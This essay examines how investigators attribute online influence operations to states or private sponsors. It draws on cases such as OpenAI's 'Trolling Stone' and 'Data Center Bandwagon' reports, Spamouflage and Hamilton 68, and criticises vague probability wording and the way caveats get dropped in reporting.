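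The study is less persuasive about fondfbr.ru, the website of a Russian foundation that published a false story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. The site used a large Russian registrar, listed its owner as a "Private Person", shared a network address with about 1,700 other sites and renewed its free security certificate roughly every 90 days. Smith and colleagues accept that honest sites do all these things, but argue that the combination increases confidence in a coordinated operation. This is doubtful, because a small Russian hobby site might have the same set-up. The free certificates were valid for only 90 days, so any site using them had to renew about that often. If each clue has a likelihood ratio close to 1, the product of the ratios is close to 1 too. The attribution rests on the foundation's known association with Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary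 group.

The order of publication can be more revealing. At least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets carried a false story that Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers had attacked each other. Some attributed it to the Telegram channel of Andrey Marochko, a known propagandist, but Tass, Russia's state news agency, had published it before he did. Marochko may have sent it to Tass first, but that would still mean direct contact between a state body and the supposed source. The story's pro-Russian slant alone could not show such contact.

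The study's most detailed case is a campaign about corruption in Ukraine. Analysts collected more than 130,000 posts from the second half of 2023 and found 86 clusters of related messages. In a subset of 50, several Telegram channels reposted the same content within one to three minutes. Many of the posts came from a single channel, and channels posing as local Ukrainian media reposted them. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 nearly identical comments under posts by major Ukrainian outlets. The comments matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia.

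Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence that Russia's involvement lay between "shaped" and "coordinated". Their evidence that the accounts were coordinated is good, but their evidence for the state's part in it is weaker, since they had no payment records or contracts. They relied instead on state media repeating the claims, claims that shifted with official rhetoric, timing, and the resources the campaign seemed to have. But patriotic volunteers who watch state television would also follow the official line, and anyone can copy a template.

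The argument is also partly circular. The analysts had classified messages as pro-Kremlin partly because they matched Kremlin propaganda. They then used that match as evidence of state involvement, although they would have found it no matter who wrote the posts. "Encouraged" seems safe on this evidence and "shaped" plausible, but "coordinated" would require evidence such as a contract.

Much of the difficulty Smith and colleagues had came from limited access to evidence. Platforms restricted researchers' access to data in 2024 and 2025. Financial records, which they consider among the clearest evidence, are mostly held by companies or the police. Ordinary people also spread the same claims as the operators, some without knowing where the claims came from. Smith and colleagues recommend using independent evidence of at least two kinds and stating the gaps openly.

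Smith and colleagues want investigators to use the scale's terms consistently, but at one point they place the corruption campaign between "state-shaped" and "state-directed", which is not a step on their scale. If specialists are inconsistent in the study that recommends the terms, newspapers will probably be even less consistent.

### Microsoft, the French method and the EU's categories

Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) keeps the three kinds of evidence but leaves out classified sources and the legal and ethical column. Microsoft planned to base most of its attributions on public data alone. The model is simpler to use, but it has no place to record the company's commercial interests. It grades how confident the analysts are, but has no scale for how deeply a state was involved. "Iran did this, with high confidence" could therefore mean that an Iranian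 ministry gave the order or that it only helped a friendly group.

VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, developed a method that lets investigators group incidents into an "information manipulation set" without first identifying the sponsor. A set is a collection of behaviours, tools and resources that seem to come from the same actor, who may be unknown. EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) applied the method to Russian operations against Europe ("FIMI" is the EU's abbreviation for foreign information manipulation and interference). A working group identified five sets: Doppelgänger, Media Brands, Undercut, Storm-1516 and Overload. The Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor, runs the first three.

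Grouping incidents into sets is a sensible way to avoid premature claims, because an investigator can say "the same people as last time" without naming a country. It also reduces double counting, since several organisations often report the same operation under different names. But five sets do not necessarily mean five sponsors, since a contractor with several clients may use the same tools for all of them. A wrong attribution can also spread, because every incident in a set gets the same label.

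Deciding what belongs in a set takes judgment too. OpenAI found that an X account in its "Tech and Tariffs" case had posted the same images of the Philippine president as accounts from an earlier Chinese operation. It considered this too little evidence to connect the two operations conclusively, which seems right, since anyone can repost an image.

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), sorts channels by their ties to a state. It classified about 3,000 of the channels that recurred most often in the incidents it recorded in 2025:

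- **Official state channels:** 2.5%
- **State-controlled outlets:** 7%
- **State-linked channels:** 4.5%
- **State-aligned channels:** 86%

The EEAS has not attributed the channels in the last group to anyone, yet it counts them among the "covert" assets. A blogger who sincerely agrees with Moscow and posts under his own name could be counted there without hiding anything. The EEAS also attributed 29% of its 540 incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and left 65% unattributed, though it reports signs that the unattributed incidents were coordinated with Russian or Chinese networks. It would still be wrong to add the 86% to the other three groups and conclude that states run all these channels.

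### "Trolling Stone"

Neither of OpenAI's two cases below fits these systems neatly. "Trolling Stone" began after Konstantin Rudnev, the alleged Russian cult leader, was arrested in Argentina. In June 2025, the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone* called him an "extravagant guru". ChatGPT users then produced material that praised him, denied any wrongdoing or attacked the Argentinian legal system. Some of these users were very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and others were likely in Argentina and Kazakhstan.

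According to OpenAI, some users wrote short general news stories that made the operation's Facebook Pages look like real newsrooms, while others translated articles about the case from Russian. Other accounts commented on those articles, so the operation was mostly replying to itself. The main exception was a series of complaints about *Rolling Stone*'s coverage, left under the magazine's Facebook and Instagram posts about music.

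Little of this attracted an audience. The Pages typically had a few hundred followers and fewer than ten interactions per post, though some regional news sites published the operation's articles.

The for-hire actor was in Pakistan and prompted in English, while the other users mostly prompted in Russian. The user in Pakistan had been told to send daily progress reports and meet the quota of 20 posts per account. A Russian-speaking user also asked ChatGPT to translate a different set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. Those instructions covered the number of posts and how to make the fake accounts look convincing. Orders therefore seem to have passed from Russian speakers to Pakistan, and an investigator with only the Pakistani logins would have found only the people receiving them.

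Nobody has shown who sponsored the operation. Somebody sympathetic to Rudnev is the obvious candidate, because nearly all the content concerned his case. Some of the Russian-language accounts also wrote promotional material for women's groups that mentioned shamanism, yoga and meditation. Press reports had described such activities as recruitment tactics for the alleged cult. If the material was for Rudnev's followers, it would tie the users to them much more closely than the comments do. But a marketing contractor could also have written it for an ordinary yoga studio, and OpenAI could not confirm what the groups were.

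Nothing OpenAI published about this operation points to the Russian government, and a campaign for the Russian state would presumably have mentioned Ukraine. An investigator used to Russian state operations might still have mistaken it for one, because it involved Russian speakers, fake local newspapers and attacks on a foreign country's courts. Healey's scale doesn't help here because every step on it describes a state, which leaves no place for a private sponsor. The evidence matrix works better because it doesn't assume a state sponsor. VIGINUM's method would also let investigators group the Pages and accounts without identifying the sponsor.

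### "Data Center Bandwagon"

OpenAI traced this operation further towards its sponsor, to what was likely a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The users generated English comments and comic strips claiming that AI data centres were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills. Some drew on a regional newspaper's genuine reporting about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in future. Likely fake accounts on X posted the material with links to real news stories.

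The same users also targeted Chinese people abroad. They asked ChatGPT for insults against the dissident known as Teacher Li, but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. Posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, they drafted messages to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in America to talk about the country's "dark side". OpenAI considered this a new tactic, because a real critic would have delivered the message.

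Attributing these posts to a government requires showing that the users worked for the company, that the company had provincial clients, and that one of those clients wanted these posts. OpenAI considers the first two likely, but it publishes no client's order for the posts and names neither the company nor a province. A province may have asked for posts about data centres, or it may have asked for criticism of America and let the company choose the subject. The company may also have chosen the topic to make its accounts look American. One of its work reports recommended lifestyle and current-affairs posts for building up new accounts, and posts about electricity bills would suit that purpose well.

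The attacks on dissidents are better evidence of a government client, since few private customers would pay for insults against Teacher Li. But the same client may not have paid for the comic strips, because a contractor can serve several customers from one set of accounts. Investigators should therefore attribute each type of content separately.

If a signed order showed that a province had commissioned the posts, China would be responsible for them under international law, because a provincial government is part of the state. But the order would not show that anyone in Beijing had approved the posts or known about them. On the published evidence, "coordinated" is a fair guess for the company's government work as a whole, but nobody can yet place the data centre posts precisely on the scale.

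### Who gains?

When documents and payments are missing, investigators often ask who benefits. Pamment and Smith include this question in their contextual evidence but warn that an operator can design a campaign to look like someone else's. Microsoft adds that several countries often want the same thing.

Asking who benefits from the data centre posts may do little to identify their sponsor. China's AI industry would gain if America built fewer data centres. So would residents who want lower bills or a quieter neighbourhood, most of whom have never heard of the operation. OpenAI, which needs data centres, gains if opposition to them looks foreign. To its credit, it described the American debate as legitimate and found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity.

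OpenAI argued partly from who would benefit when it discussed the accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT's security. It noted that the claims appeared during a tariff dispute and after a Communist Party meeting that had made AI a priority. It also compared them to earlier campaigns against rare earth companies, another industry that Beijing considers strategic. But Chinese plans list many strategic industries and trade disputes are frequent, so the same argument would fit an attack on almost any large American technology company. The accounts' repeated sharing of posts from the "Tech and Tariffs" network is much better evidence.

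Suppose, as a rough estimate, that 95% of the operations Beijing directs serve its interests, and that 80% of the Chinese operations it does not direct also do, because contractors and volunteers share its aims or hope to please it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. An investigator who started with a 30% probability that Beijing directed an operation would raise it to only 34% after learning that the operation served Beijing's interests.

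Knowing who benefits from an operation is more informative when few others would gain. Few people outside Rudnev's circle had a reason to pay for thousands of comments about his court case, so the content of the comments greatly narrows the list of possible sponsors. But a follower acting without Rudnev's knowledge would have ordered the same comments, so the likelihood ratio between Rudnev and such a follower is again about 1.

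Timing can also strengthen the argument if the operators appear to know something that was not yet public. Posts that defend a government's decision the day before it is announced suggest contact with somebody inside the government, whereas posts made the day after could be based on news reports alone.

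## How sure the reports say they are

Investigators who attribute an operation also have to tell readers how sure they are. US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It requires analysts to express likelihood with one of seven terms, each with a range of percentages. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

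| US terms | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
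| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Neighboring ranges on the American scale share an endpoint, so an analyst who puts a judgment at 80% can call it either "likely" or "very likely". The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who arrives at 77% has to round up or down. The same judgment can also sound quite different on the two scales. A 42% chance that a network is Russian is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

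### Probable but thinly supported

An analyst can judge a claim probable even when the evidence for it is limited. The directive therefore has a second measure, analytic confidence, which reflects the quality and quantity of the sources, the reasoning, and how well the analyst understands the topic.

The International Burke Institute is a good example. In the illustrative matrix, a state-linked sponsor came out at 76%, which is "likely" on the American scale, but at only 27% without the leaked plan and the Telegram channels. An analyst could write:

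> The institute's sponsor is likely linked to the Russian state. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on a leaked plan that does not name the institute and on Telegram channels that may have served another client.

Suppose that a platform's complete records trace a different network to an office that two contractors share, and that the contractor with a government client wrote 76% of the posts. The chance that this contractor wrote a randomly chosen post is also 76%, but confidence is high because there is little left to learn that could change the figure. By contrast, one new record favoring a state-linked sponsor with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the probability for the Burke Institute from 76% to 98%, and an equally strong record against such a sponsor would cut it to 14%. The UK government similarly describes confidence as the "soundness and stability" of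 a judgment's foundations.

The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. If they write "We have high confidence that the operators are likely Russian", some readers will take "high" as the probability and others will wonder whether to go by "high" or "likely". A 2019 research note from the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence officers, reports that such sentences confused senior officials.

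The same note criticizes the directive for never defining the confidence levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but they disagreed about the criteria. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, while only some considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the possibility of deception. An agency that doesn't consider deception might give high confidence to an attribution based on a detailed ChatGPT log, while one that does might give it moderate confidence because somebody could have planted the log. The note also says that analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default, which tells readers very little.

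British analysts have clearer criteria for judging confidence. They rate the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They then explain the remaining uncertainty and, where possible, what would reduce it.

Likelihood and confidence are separate but not independent. The National Intelligence University uses invented forecasts of one country invading another to show this, accepting "probably" with moderate confidence but calling "almost certainly" with low confidence nonsensical. This seems right, because flimsy evidence doesn't justify a probability as high as 95%. A base rate can justify an extreme probability without much evidence about the particular case, but the base rate is then good evidence itself, so confidence shouldn't be low. Since nobody has a reliable base rate for influence operations, an investigator who has little besides a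 suspicious topic should avoid very high or very low probabilities.

### How readers understand the words

In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Heuer later described an experiment in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in their probability phrase. The officers broadly agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely on most of the other phrases.

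Publishing a scale only partly solves this. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the directive's terms on 924 people. Without a guide, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. This rose to 66% when the range appeared in brackets right after the words, but a link to the full table helped little. Readers of a takedown report are even less likely to look up a definition in another document.

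Another approach is to base the scale on what readers already take the words to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built such scales in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood them better than the official ones. The British government says it chose its terms partly in this way. But even a well-chosen word covers a range, so any company that publishes attributions could easily improve them by adding the numbers, as in "very likely (80–95%)".

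### The wording of public attributions

At least one company, Microsoft, defines its confidence levels. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for a higher rating. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated. Microsoft took these definitions from a 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. It also tells its analysts to use words such as "probably" and "likely", but gives no percentages for them.

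OpenAI uses many such words in its reports without defining them. By contrast, the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tell British intelligence analysts to state and explain any probability wording that is not on the Yardstick.

The table below compares twelve attributions from 2025 and 2026, with the original wording in quotation marks. Two are from OpenAI's October 2025 cases. *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) covers a returning Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, and *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) covers posts about the South China Sea, Hong Kong and American politics.

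| Source and case | Level of the claim | Words of certainty | Evidence shown | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Stop News, 2025 | Country, type of organisation | "originated in Russia"; "appeared consistent with" a marketing company | Links to an operation exposed in 2024 | The company and its client |
| OpenAI: Nine-emdash Line, 2025 | Country | "potentially affiliated with" an operation from China | Posts on several regional topics | Whether the accounts belonged to the operation |
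| OpenAI: Trolling Stone, 2026 | Countries | "very likely originated in" three countries, "likely" in two more | Matching posts, Page managers' locations, instructions | The sponsor |
| OpenAI: Fish Food, 2026 | Organisation | "linked to" Rybar | Matching texts on Rybar's own channels | Who ran the other accounts |
| OpenAI: Cyber special operations, 2026 | State body | "linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement" | Status reports, a rare hashtag | The agency and the number of staff |
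| OpenAI: Data Center Bandwagon, 2026 | Company with government clients | "likely" | Work reports, matching posts | The company, the province and who ordered the posts |
| OpenAI: Tech and Tariffs, 2026 | Country, possible state body | "likely originated in China"; vocabulary "consistent with" the public security system | Prompts, links between X accounts | The institution |
| OpenAI: Burke Institute, 2026 | Country | "very likely originated in Russia" | Russian prompts, matching posts | The sponsor and the role of people in Israel |
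| Meta: Burke Institute, 2026 | Country | Has links to people in Russia | Accounts, Pages, advertising payments | The organisation and the sponsor |
| Anthropic: influence-for-hire service, 2025 | Possible state clients | Resembles state-affiliated campaigns | Instructions for more than 100 accounts | The clients |
| Google: YouTube channels, 2025 | Country | "linked to" China | Languages and topics of the videos | The organisation |
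| VIGINUM: Storm-1516, 2025 | Foreign involvement | Meets the legal criteria for foreign digital interference | 77 incidents with shared methods | State direction, which the criteria do not require |

OpenAI wrote that the ChatGPT accounts "very likely originated in" Russia. If it uses "very likely" as the US directive does, the probability is 80 to 95%. That probability applies only to the accounts' origin, not to whether Russia's government was behind them.

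Reports that describe a user as "linked to" an organization don't state what the relationship is or how probable it is. A user linked to Rybar could be an employee, a supplier or a customer. In "Fish Food", the evidence for the link is strong, because the user's texts appeared on Rybar's own channels. Google's bulletins use the same phrase for YouTube channels, but usually give little more than the channels' language and topic.

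"Associated with" is just as vague, and usually describes a person's tie to an institution. An individual "associated with Chinese law enforcement" might be a serving officer, a contractor or a former employee, and any of them might be acting without orders. OpenAI described the ChatGPT account as "linked to" this individual, so the account is connected to the police only through two undefined relationships.

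The weakest phrase is "consistent with", which means only that the evidence does not contradict the explanation. "Stop News" might look as much like the work of a marketing company as of a political party's media team, which would make the likelihood ratio between them about 1. Investigators should use the phrase only if they also name the other explanations that fit.

VIGINUM's wording differs from the other reports' because French law defines foreign digital interference. The definition requires the involvement of a foreign state or a foreign non-state entity, among other conditions, so an operation can meet it without any government having ordered it.

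### Where the wording slips

OpenAI sometimes varies how confidently it words an attribution within a single case. In August 2026, it described the accounts that promoted the Burke Institute as "originating in Russia", then as having "very likely originated in Russia", and later as "ChatGPT users in Russia". In its October 2025 overview, OpenAI called what was apparently the "Stop News" operation "likely Russia-origin", but it omitted "likely" in the case study. It described the "Nine-emdash Line" accounts as "linked to" the operation in the summary, but only as "potentially affiliated with" it in the text.

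These differences in wording may just be attempts to avoid repetition, which is a bad idea in an attribution. The US directive tells analysts to explain how a major judgment differs from earlier ones. Without such an explanation, readers can't tell whether OpenAI found new evidence or just chose a different word.

A single "likely" can also cover too many claims. In the data centre case, OpenAI wrote that the operators were "likely" part of a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. This claims that they belonged to such a team, that the team was part of a private company, and that the company had provincial clients. If each claim has a 70% probability given the ones before it, the probability of all three is only about 34%, which the American scale calls "unlikely". OpenAI may well have meant that all three together were likely, but then at least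 some of the claims must be considerably more probable than 70%.

Caveats tend to disappear when people repeat a finding. In February 2026, OpenAI relayed one user's claim that teams in a Chinese province had experimented with locally run Chinese models, and said it could not confirm this. Four months later, OpenAI cited that report and stated as fact that China's national strategy "emphasizes" such models.

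News coverage also drops caveats, and does so faster. Antoniuk wrote that, according to OpenAI, Russian operatives "appeared to control" the Latin American research centre, but the summary of the same article calls the operation "run by Russians". The headline of Huo (2026), *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, also gives nationalities without qualification. Headlines have to be short, so a company that wants news coverage to keep its caveat should put it in the title of its own report.

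### What would 80% mean?

Smith and colleagues want every organisation that publishes attributions to use a shared numerical scale. Each major claim would come with a confidence range, the kinds of evidence behind it and a short explanation of the main gaps. They also conclude that a robust attribution needs independent indicators from at least two of the three evidence categories.

These are sensible conditions, but the numbers in the study are confusing. Its comparison table includes several scales from 0 to 100. On the scales attributed there to Microsoft and to the framework by Palmertz and colleagues, 60 to 79 is "high confidence" and 80 to 100 is "very high". On STIX, a format for exchanging data about threats, 60 to 79 is "medium" and 80 to 100 is "high". Smith and colleagues rated their attribution of the Ukrainian corruption campaign "High (≥80%)" without saying which scale they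 used. That rating fits STIX, but the same number would be "very high" on the other two scales.

The column for Microsoft is also doubtful. Microsoft's paper has three levels instead of five and attaches no numbers to them. Smith and colleagues describe both Microsoft's model and the Palmertz framework as having three levels, on the same page as the table that gives each five.

A deeper problem is that the study uses one number for both likelihood and confidence. Smith and colleagues rated their confidence as high and explained this as a likelihood above 80%, mixing the two in the way the US directive tries to prevent. A reader can't tell whether another piece of evidence would barely move the figure or cut it in half. Smith and colleagues also decided that the lack of payment records and internal documents did not undermine the rating, though it should at least have lowered their confidence.

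Smith and colleagues rated the technical evidence "moderate–high" and the behavioural and contextual evidence "high", then gave the overall rating. They did not calculate the 80%, and they offer no rule for turning the three grades into a percentage.

Percentages are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the judgments rated 80% turn out to be true. Researchers can check this for forecasts because the predicted event eventually happens or doesn't. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. Attributions are much harder to check because the answer may never come out. A leak, a confession or a trial sometimes reveals who ran an operation, but these cases are not a random sample, since leaks probably come more often from large contractors than from small teams.

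Calibration is also hard to judge from a small number of cases. Suppose an investigator has rated many attributions at 80%, and later evidence settles ten of them and shows that eight were right, which matches the rating exactly. An investigator whose attributions are right 80% of the time would get exactly eight out of ten about 30% of the time, but one who is right only 60% of the time would still do so about 12% of the time. The result therefore favours the better investigator by a likelihood ratio of only 2.5.

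Artificial cases could provide more data. A company could give its investigators files on invented operations, with the sponsor known only to whoever wrote them, much as Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted fictional campaigns among real Telegram channels. But the investigators would know they were being tested, and invented cases are probably tidier than real ones. Investigators could also make predictions about evidence they haven't seen yet, such as "there is a 70% chance that these six accounts share a device" or "a German version of this website will appear within a year". The platform could check the first prediction, and anyone could check the second. Enough of these predictions would show whether things the investigators call 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time, although good results would not prove that the same people are right about sponsors.

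### How the Spamouflage attribution hardened

Most attributions do not change after publication. Spamouflage, a Chinese network, is an exception, because several organisations investigated it over seven years and their claims became more specific.

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, gave the Spamouflage network its name in 2019 because its accounts hid political posts among spam. The accounts praised the Chinese government and attacked the Hong Kong protesters and Guo Wengui, an exiled businessman. Shared content and similar behaviour showed that the accounts were coordinated, and their topics suggested that they supported the Chinese government. This evidence did not identify the organisation behind them, and Graphika did not name one.

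In 2022, the network began targeting companies that threatened China's dominance in rare earths. According to OpenAI's summary of work by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant, it first targeted Lynas Rare Earths over a processing plant planned for Texas, then a Canadian and an American company after announcements about new production in North America. This strengthened the case that the operators served Chinese state interests, because patriotic citizens acting on their own seldom follow an Australian mining company's permits. However, a contractor for a state-owned firm would have had the same targets as a ministry.

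The evidence about organisation came in April 2023, when the US Justice Department charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, who allegedly belonged to a unit called the 912 Special Project Working Group. Prosecutors said that the officers had used fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad, and had orders to promote good news about China and suppress bad news. For the first time, the public evidence included named people, their employer and their tasks. But the charges did not attribute the whole of Spamouflage to the unit, and no court has tested the allegations because the officers are presumably in China.

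In August of that year, Meta removed about 7,700 Facebook accounts and linked Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Meta found that groups of operators in different parts of China shared internet infrastructure and seemed to receive their content from a central source. They worked in shifts, with breaks for lunch and supper on Beijing time. This is good evidence of an organised workforce in China, but employees of a private company could show the same pattern. Meta did not publish its evidence linking the workforce to the police, so accepting that link depends on trusting Meta. The American charges make the link more believable because they had already described police officers doing very similar work.

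OpenAI provided the next evidence in May 2024, when it linked Spamouflage to revealscum.com, a website exposing dissidents. The user behind the 2026 status reports later attributed the site to "cyber special operations" teams. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi also used Pixiv and Blogspot, as Spamouflage had in 2023.

These connections support Meta's attribution, although the user could have known about the website without having worked on it. If OpenAI inferred the user's tie to law enforcement partly from how much the work resembled Spamouflage, that tie isn't independent evidence that the police run Spamouflage.

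It is also unclear how much of the network the police run. Outsiders gave the name "Spamouflage" to a pattern of behaviour that several teams may share. The company in the data centre case pursued some of the same dissidents, apparently for provincial governments, so contractors may be responsible for some of the activity that investigators have labelled Spamouflage. In the directive's terms, it is very likely that people working for the Chinese police ran at least part of Spamouflage. Confidence in that judgment should be moderate, because the most specific evidence is either unpublished or untested in court.

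## How investigators get it wrong and who can check them

Companies that publish attributions almost never withdraw one. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken*, which introduces Pamment and Smith's 2022 study, counts more than 350 takedowns that Google, Facebook and Twitter had announced since 2018. The companies usually named a culprit but rarely shared the evidence. There seems to be no well-known case in which one of them later said it had blamed the wrong party. They can hardly have been right every time, so it is more likely that few outsiders could prove them wrong.

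### Ordinary users on a Russian list

The best-documented dispute concerns Hamilton 68, an online dashboard that the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched in August 2017. It showed which hashtags, topics and links were popular among 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance had linked to Russian influence. Reporters used it for stories about Russian bots stirring up a series of American controversies, but they could not check whose accounts these were because the Alliance kept the list secret.

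Twitter was able to check the list by reconstructing it from the dashboard's requests for Twitter data. According to The Federalist (2023), a conservative magazine, Twitter counted 644 accounts and found that only 36, or under 6%, were registered in Russia. *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (Taibbi, 2023) published internal emails in which employees called the accounts "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". One account belonged to a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution. Yoel Roth, a Twitter executive, wanted to threaten to release the list, but colleagues were wary of a public fight with a well-connected organisation. Twitter told some reporters of its doubts off the record, and the people on the list found out in 2023.

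The Alliance for Securing Democracy's published method covered accounts that the Russian government probably ran, patriotic supporters of Russia, and very active users who spread Russian media themes, perhaps without knowing it. The Alliance had never claimed that Russia controlled every account. It estimated that the list was at least 98% accurate, so at most 12 accounts might not belong. But an American who sincerely shared RT articles counted as a correct entry. The 98% therefore described how well the method found people who spread certain themes, but many readers thought the dashboard tracked Russians.

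Twitter's figure has its own weakness, because a Russian operator posing as a Texan would try not to register in Russia. In its 2023 reply, the Alliance for Securing Democracy added that some of the supposedly ordinary users had contributed to RT. Those contributions may explain why the method selected them, but they don't make the users part of an operation. The Alliance also wrote that its team "did not individually review or verify all accounts", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that the team manually reviewed the final list.

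Taibbi's account also needs checking, because he calls the dashboard a scam, which goes further than the emails he quotes, and he acknowledges that a third party ran the searches and may have left material out. DiResta (2026) says that in a later instalment of the same series, Taibbi cropped an email to misrepresent a research project. She has a stake in the argument because she worked on that project, but she published the full email in *Virality Project*, where readers can see it.

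About six months after the launch, the Alliance tried to correct its readers by publishing the German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, which addressed mistakes the media and government were making with the data. The mistakes continued, and the Alliance retired the dashboard in December 2018. Its successor tracked only accounts the Alliance could openly tie to governments or their media. This is a much better design because anyone can see the list.

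### Expectation in place of evidence

Heuer's warning about expectations also applies outside intelligence agencies. In May 2026, officials in Box Elder County, Utah, approved Stratos, a 40,000-acre data centre, and hundreds of people protested. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality and the project's lead investor, noticed what he called an "immediate spike in misinformation". He said on Fox News that his team had examined IP addresses and found two Chinese "cells" in Utah. According to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), he meant a nonprofit called Alliance for a Better Utah and a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates.

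We would expect angry posts to spike after officials approve an unpopular project whether or not China was involved, so the spike's likelihood ratio is close to 1. IP addresses would not have shown who paid for the posts, and outsiders normally can't see the addresses behind social media accounts. NPR, which produced the story, did a simpler check of the nonprofit's tax documents. The group had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in the previous decade. The group says O'Leary had claimed that the Chinese Communist Party was sending millions.

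Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, reports that O'Leary first called his evidence "irrefutable", later said he had "no evidence", and now faces a defamation suit. Few retractions on this subject are clearer, though O'Leary is an investor with a project to defend, not a professional investigator.

The base rate should have made him cautious. In a Gallup poll that year, 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. Even if every covert Chinese account that discussed data centres opposed them, and ordinary users posted in line with the poll, an opposing post would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.71).

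Finding that foreigners run a page doesn't establish their motive either. Graphika found Facebook pages that used AI-generated pictures to attack data centres, often run by administrators in Bangladesh. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports Graphika's view that these pages may exist only to make money. An investigator looking for foreign influence would have found foreigners, fake-looking pages and hostile content, and could still have been wrong about the motive.

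### A claim that grew as others repeated it

O'Leary's video used a graphic from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. In a report, the institute claimed that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists with Chinese backing were working together against data centres. WIRED points out that part of the report's evidence was Chinese coverage of protests and electricity prices, topics that American outlets had covered many times. House Republicans then cited the same report in a letter asking the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. Someone who saw both the video and the letter might have mistaken them for two independent sources that agreed.

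OpenAI published its "Data Center Bandwagon" findings about a week after the letter. OpenAI had found fake accounts, and its report contained nothing about China paying American activists, even though the findings seemed to confirm the theory.

Others then repeated OpenAI's claim in stronger terms. OpenAI had written that "PRC-origin influence operators" were testing narratives against AI infrastructure. FDD (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, quoted the rest of that phrase but replaced the operators with "Beijing". AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, called China an "extraordinarily influential force" based on a report that had found no meaningful spread. Even Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement*, which criticised the political use of the findings, referred to "state-backed Chinese hackers", although OpenAI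 had described no hacking. CyberScoop was more careful this time and noted that OpenAI had not directly attributed the operations to the Chinese government.

In August, X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy in a possibly manipulative way. Axios reported these numbers correctly in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), but they do not support that headline. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that Chinese bots were not saying much about data centres, which fits the numbers better. Masley reviewed the early reports in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* and found definite foreign interest but no clear evidence of a meaningful effect.

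### Campaigns by friendly states

Expectations also affect whom investigators look for. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed accounts that had secretly promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East. The companies gave some of the data to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published *Unheard Voice* (2022). The campaigns had run for almost five years using the usual methods, including AI-generated faces, sham news outlets and online petitions. They had little success, and the average tweet got 0.49 likes.

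The researchers found some good clues. Accounts aimed at Afghanistan, Central Asia, Iran and the Arab world were usually most active between noon and 6 pm GMT. People who really lived in Kazakhstan and Iraq, three hours apart, would probably have been most active at different times. Accounts in three of the groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, which suggests scheduling software. One account that posed as a person in Iraq had previously claimed to operate on behalf of the US military. But Facebook listed administrators in France for four of the pages, while Meta said the network came from the United States.

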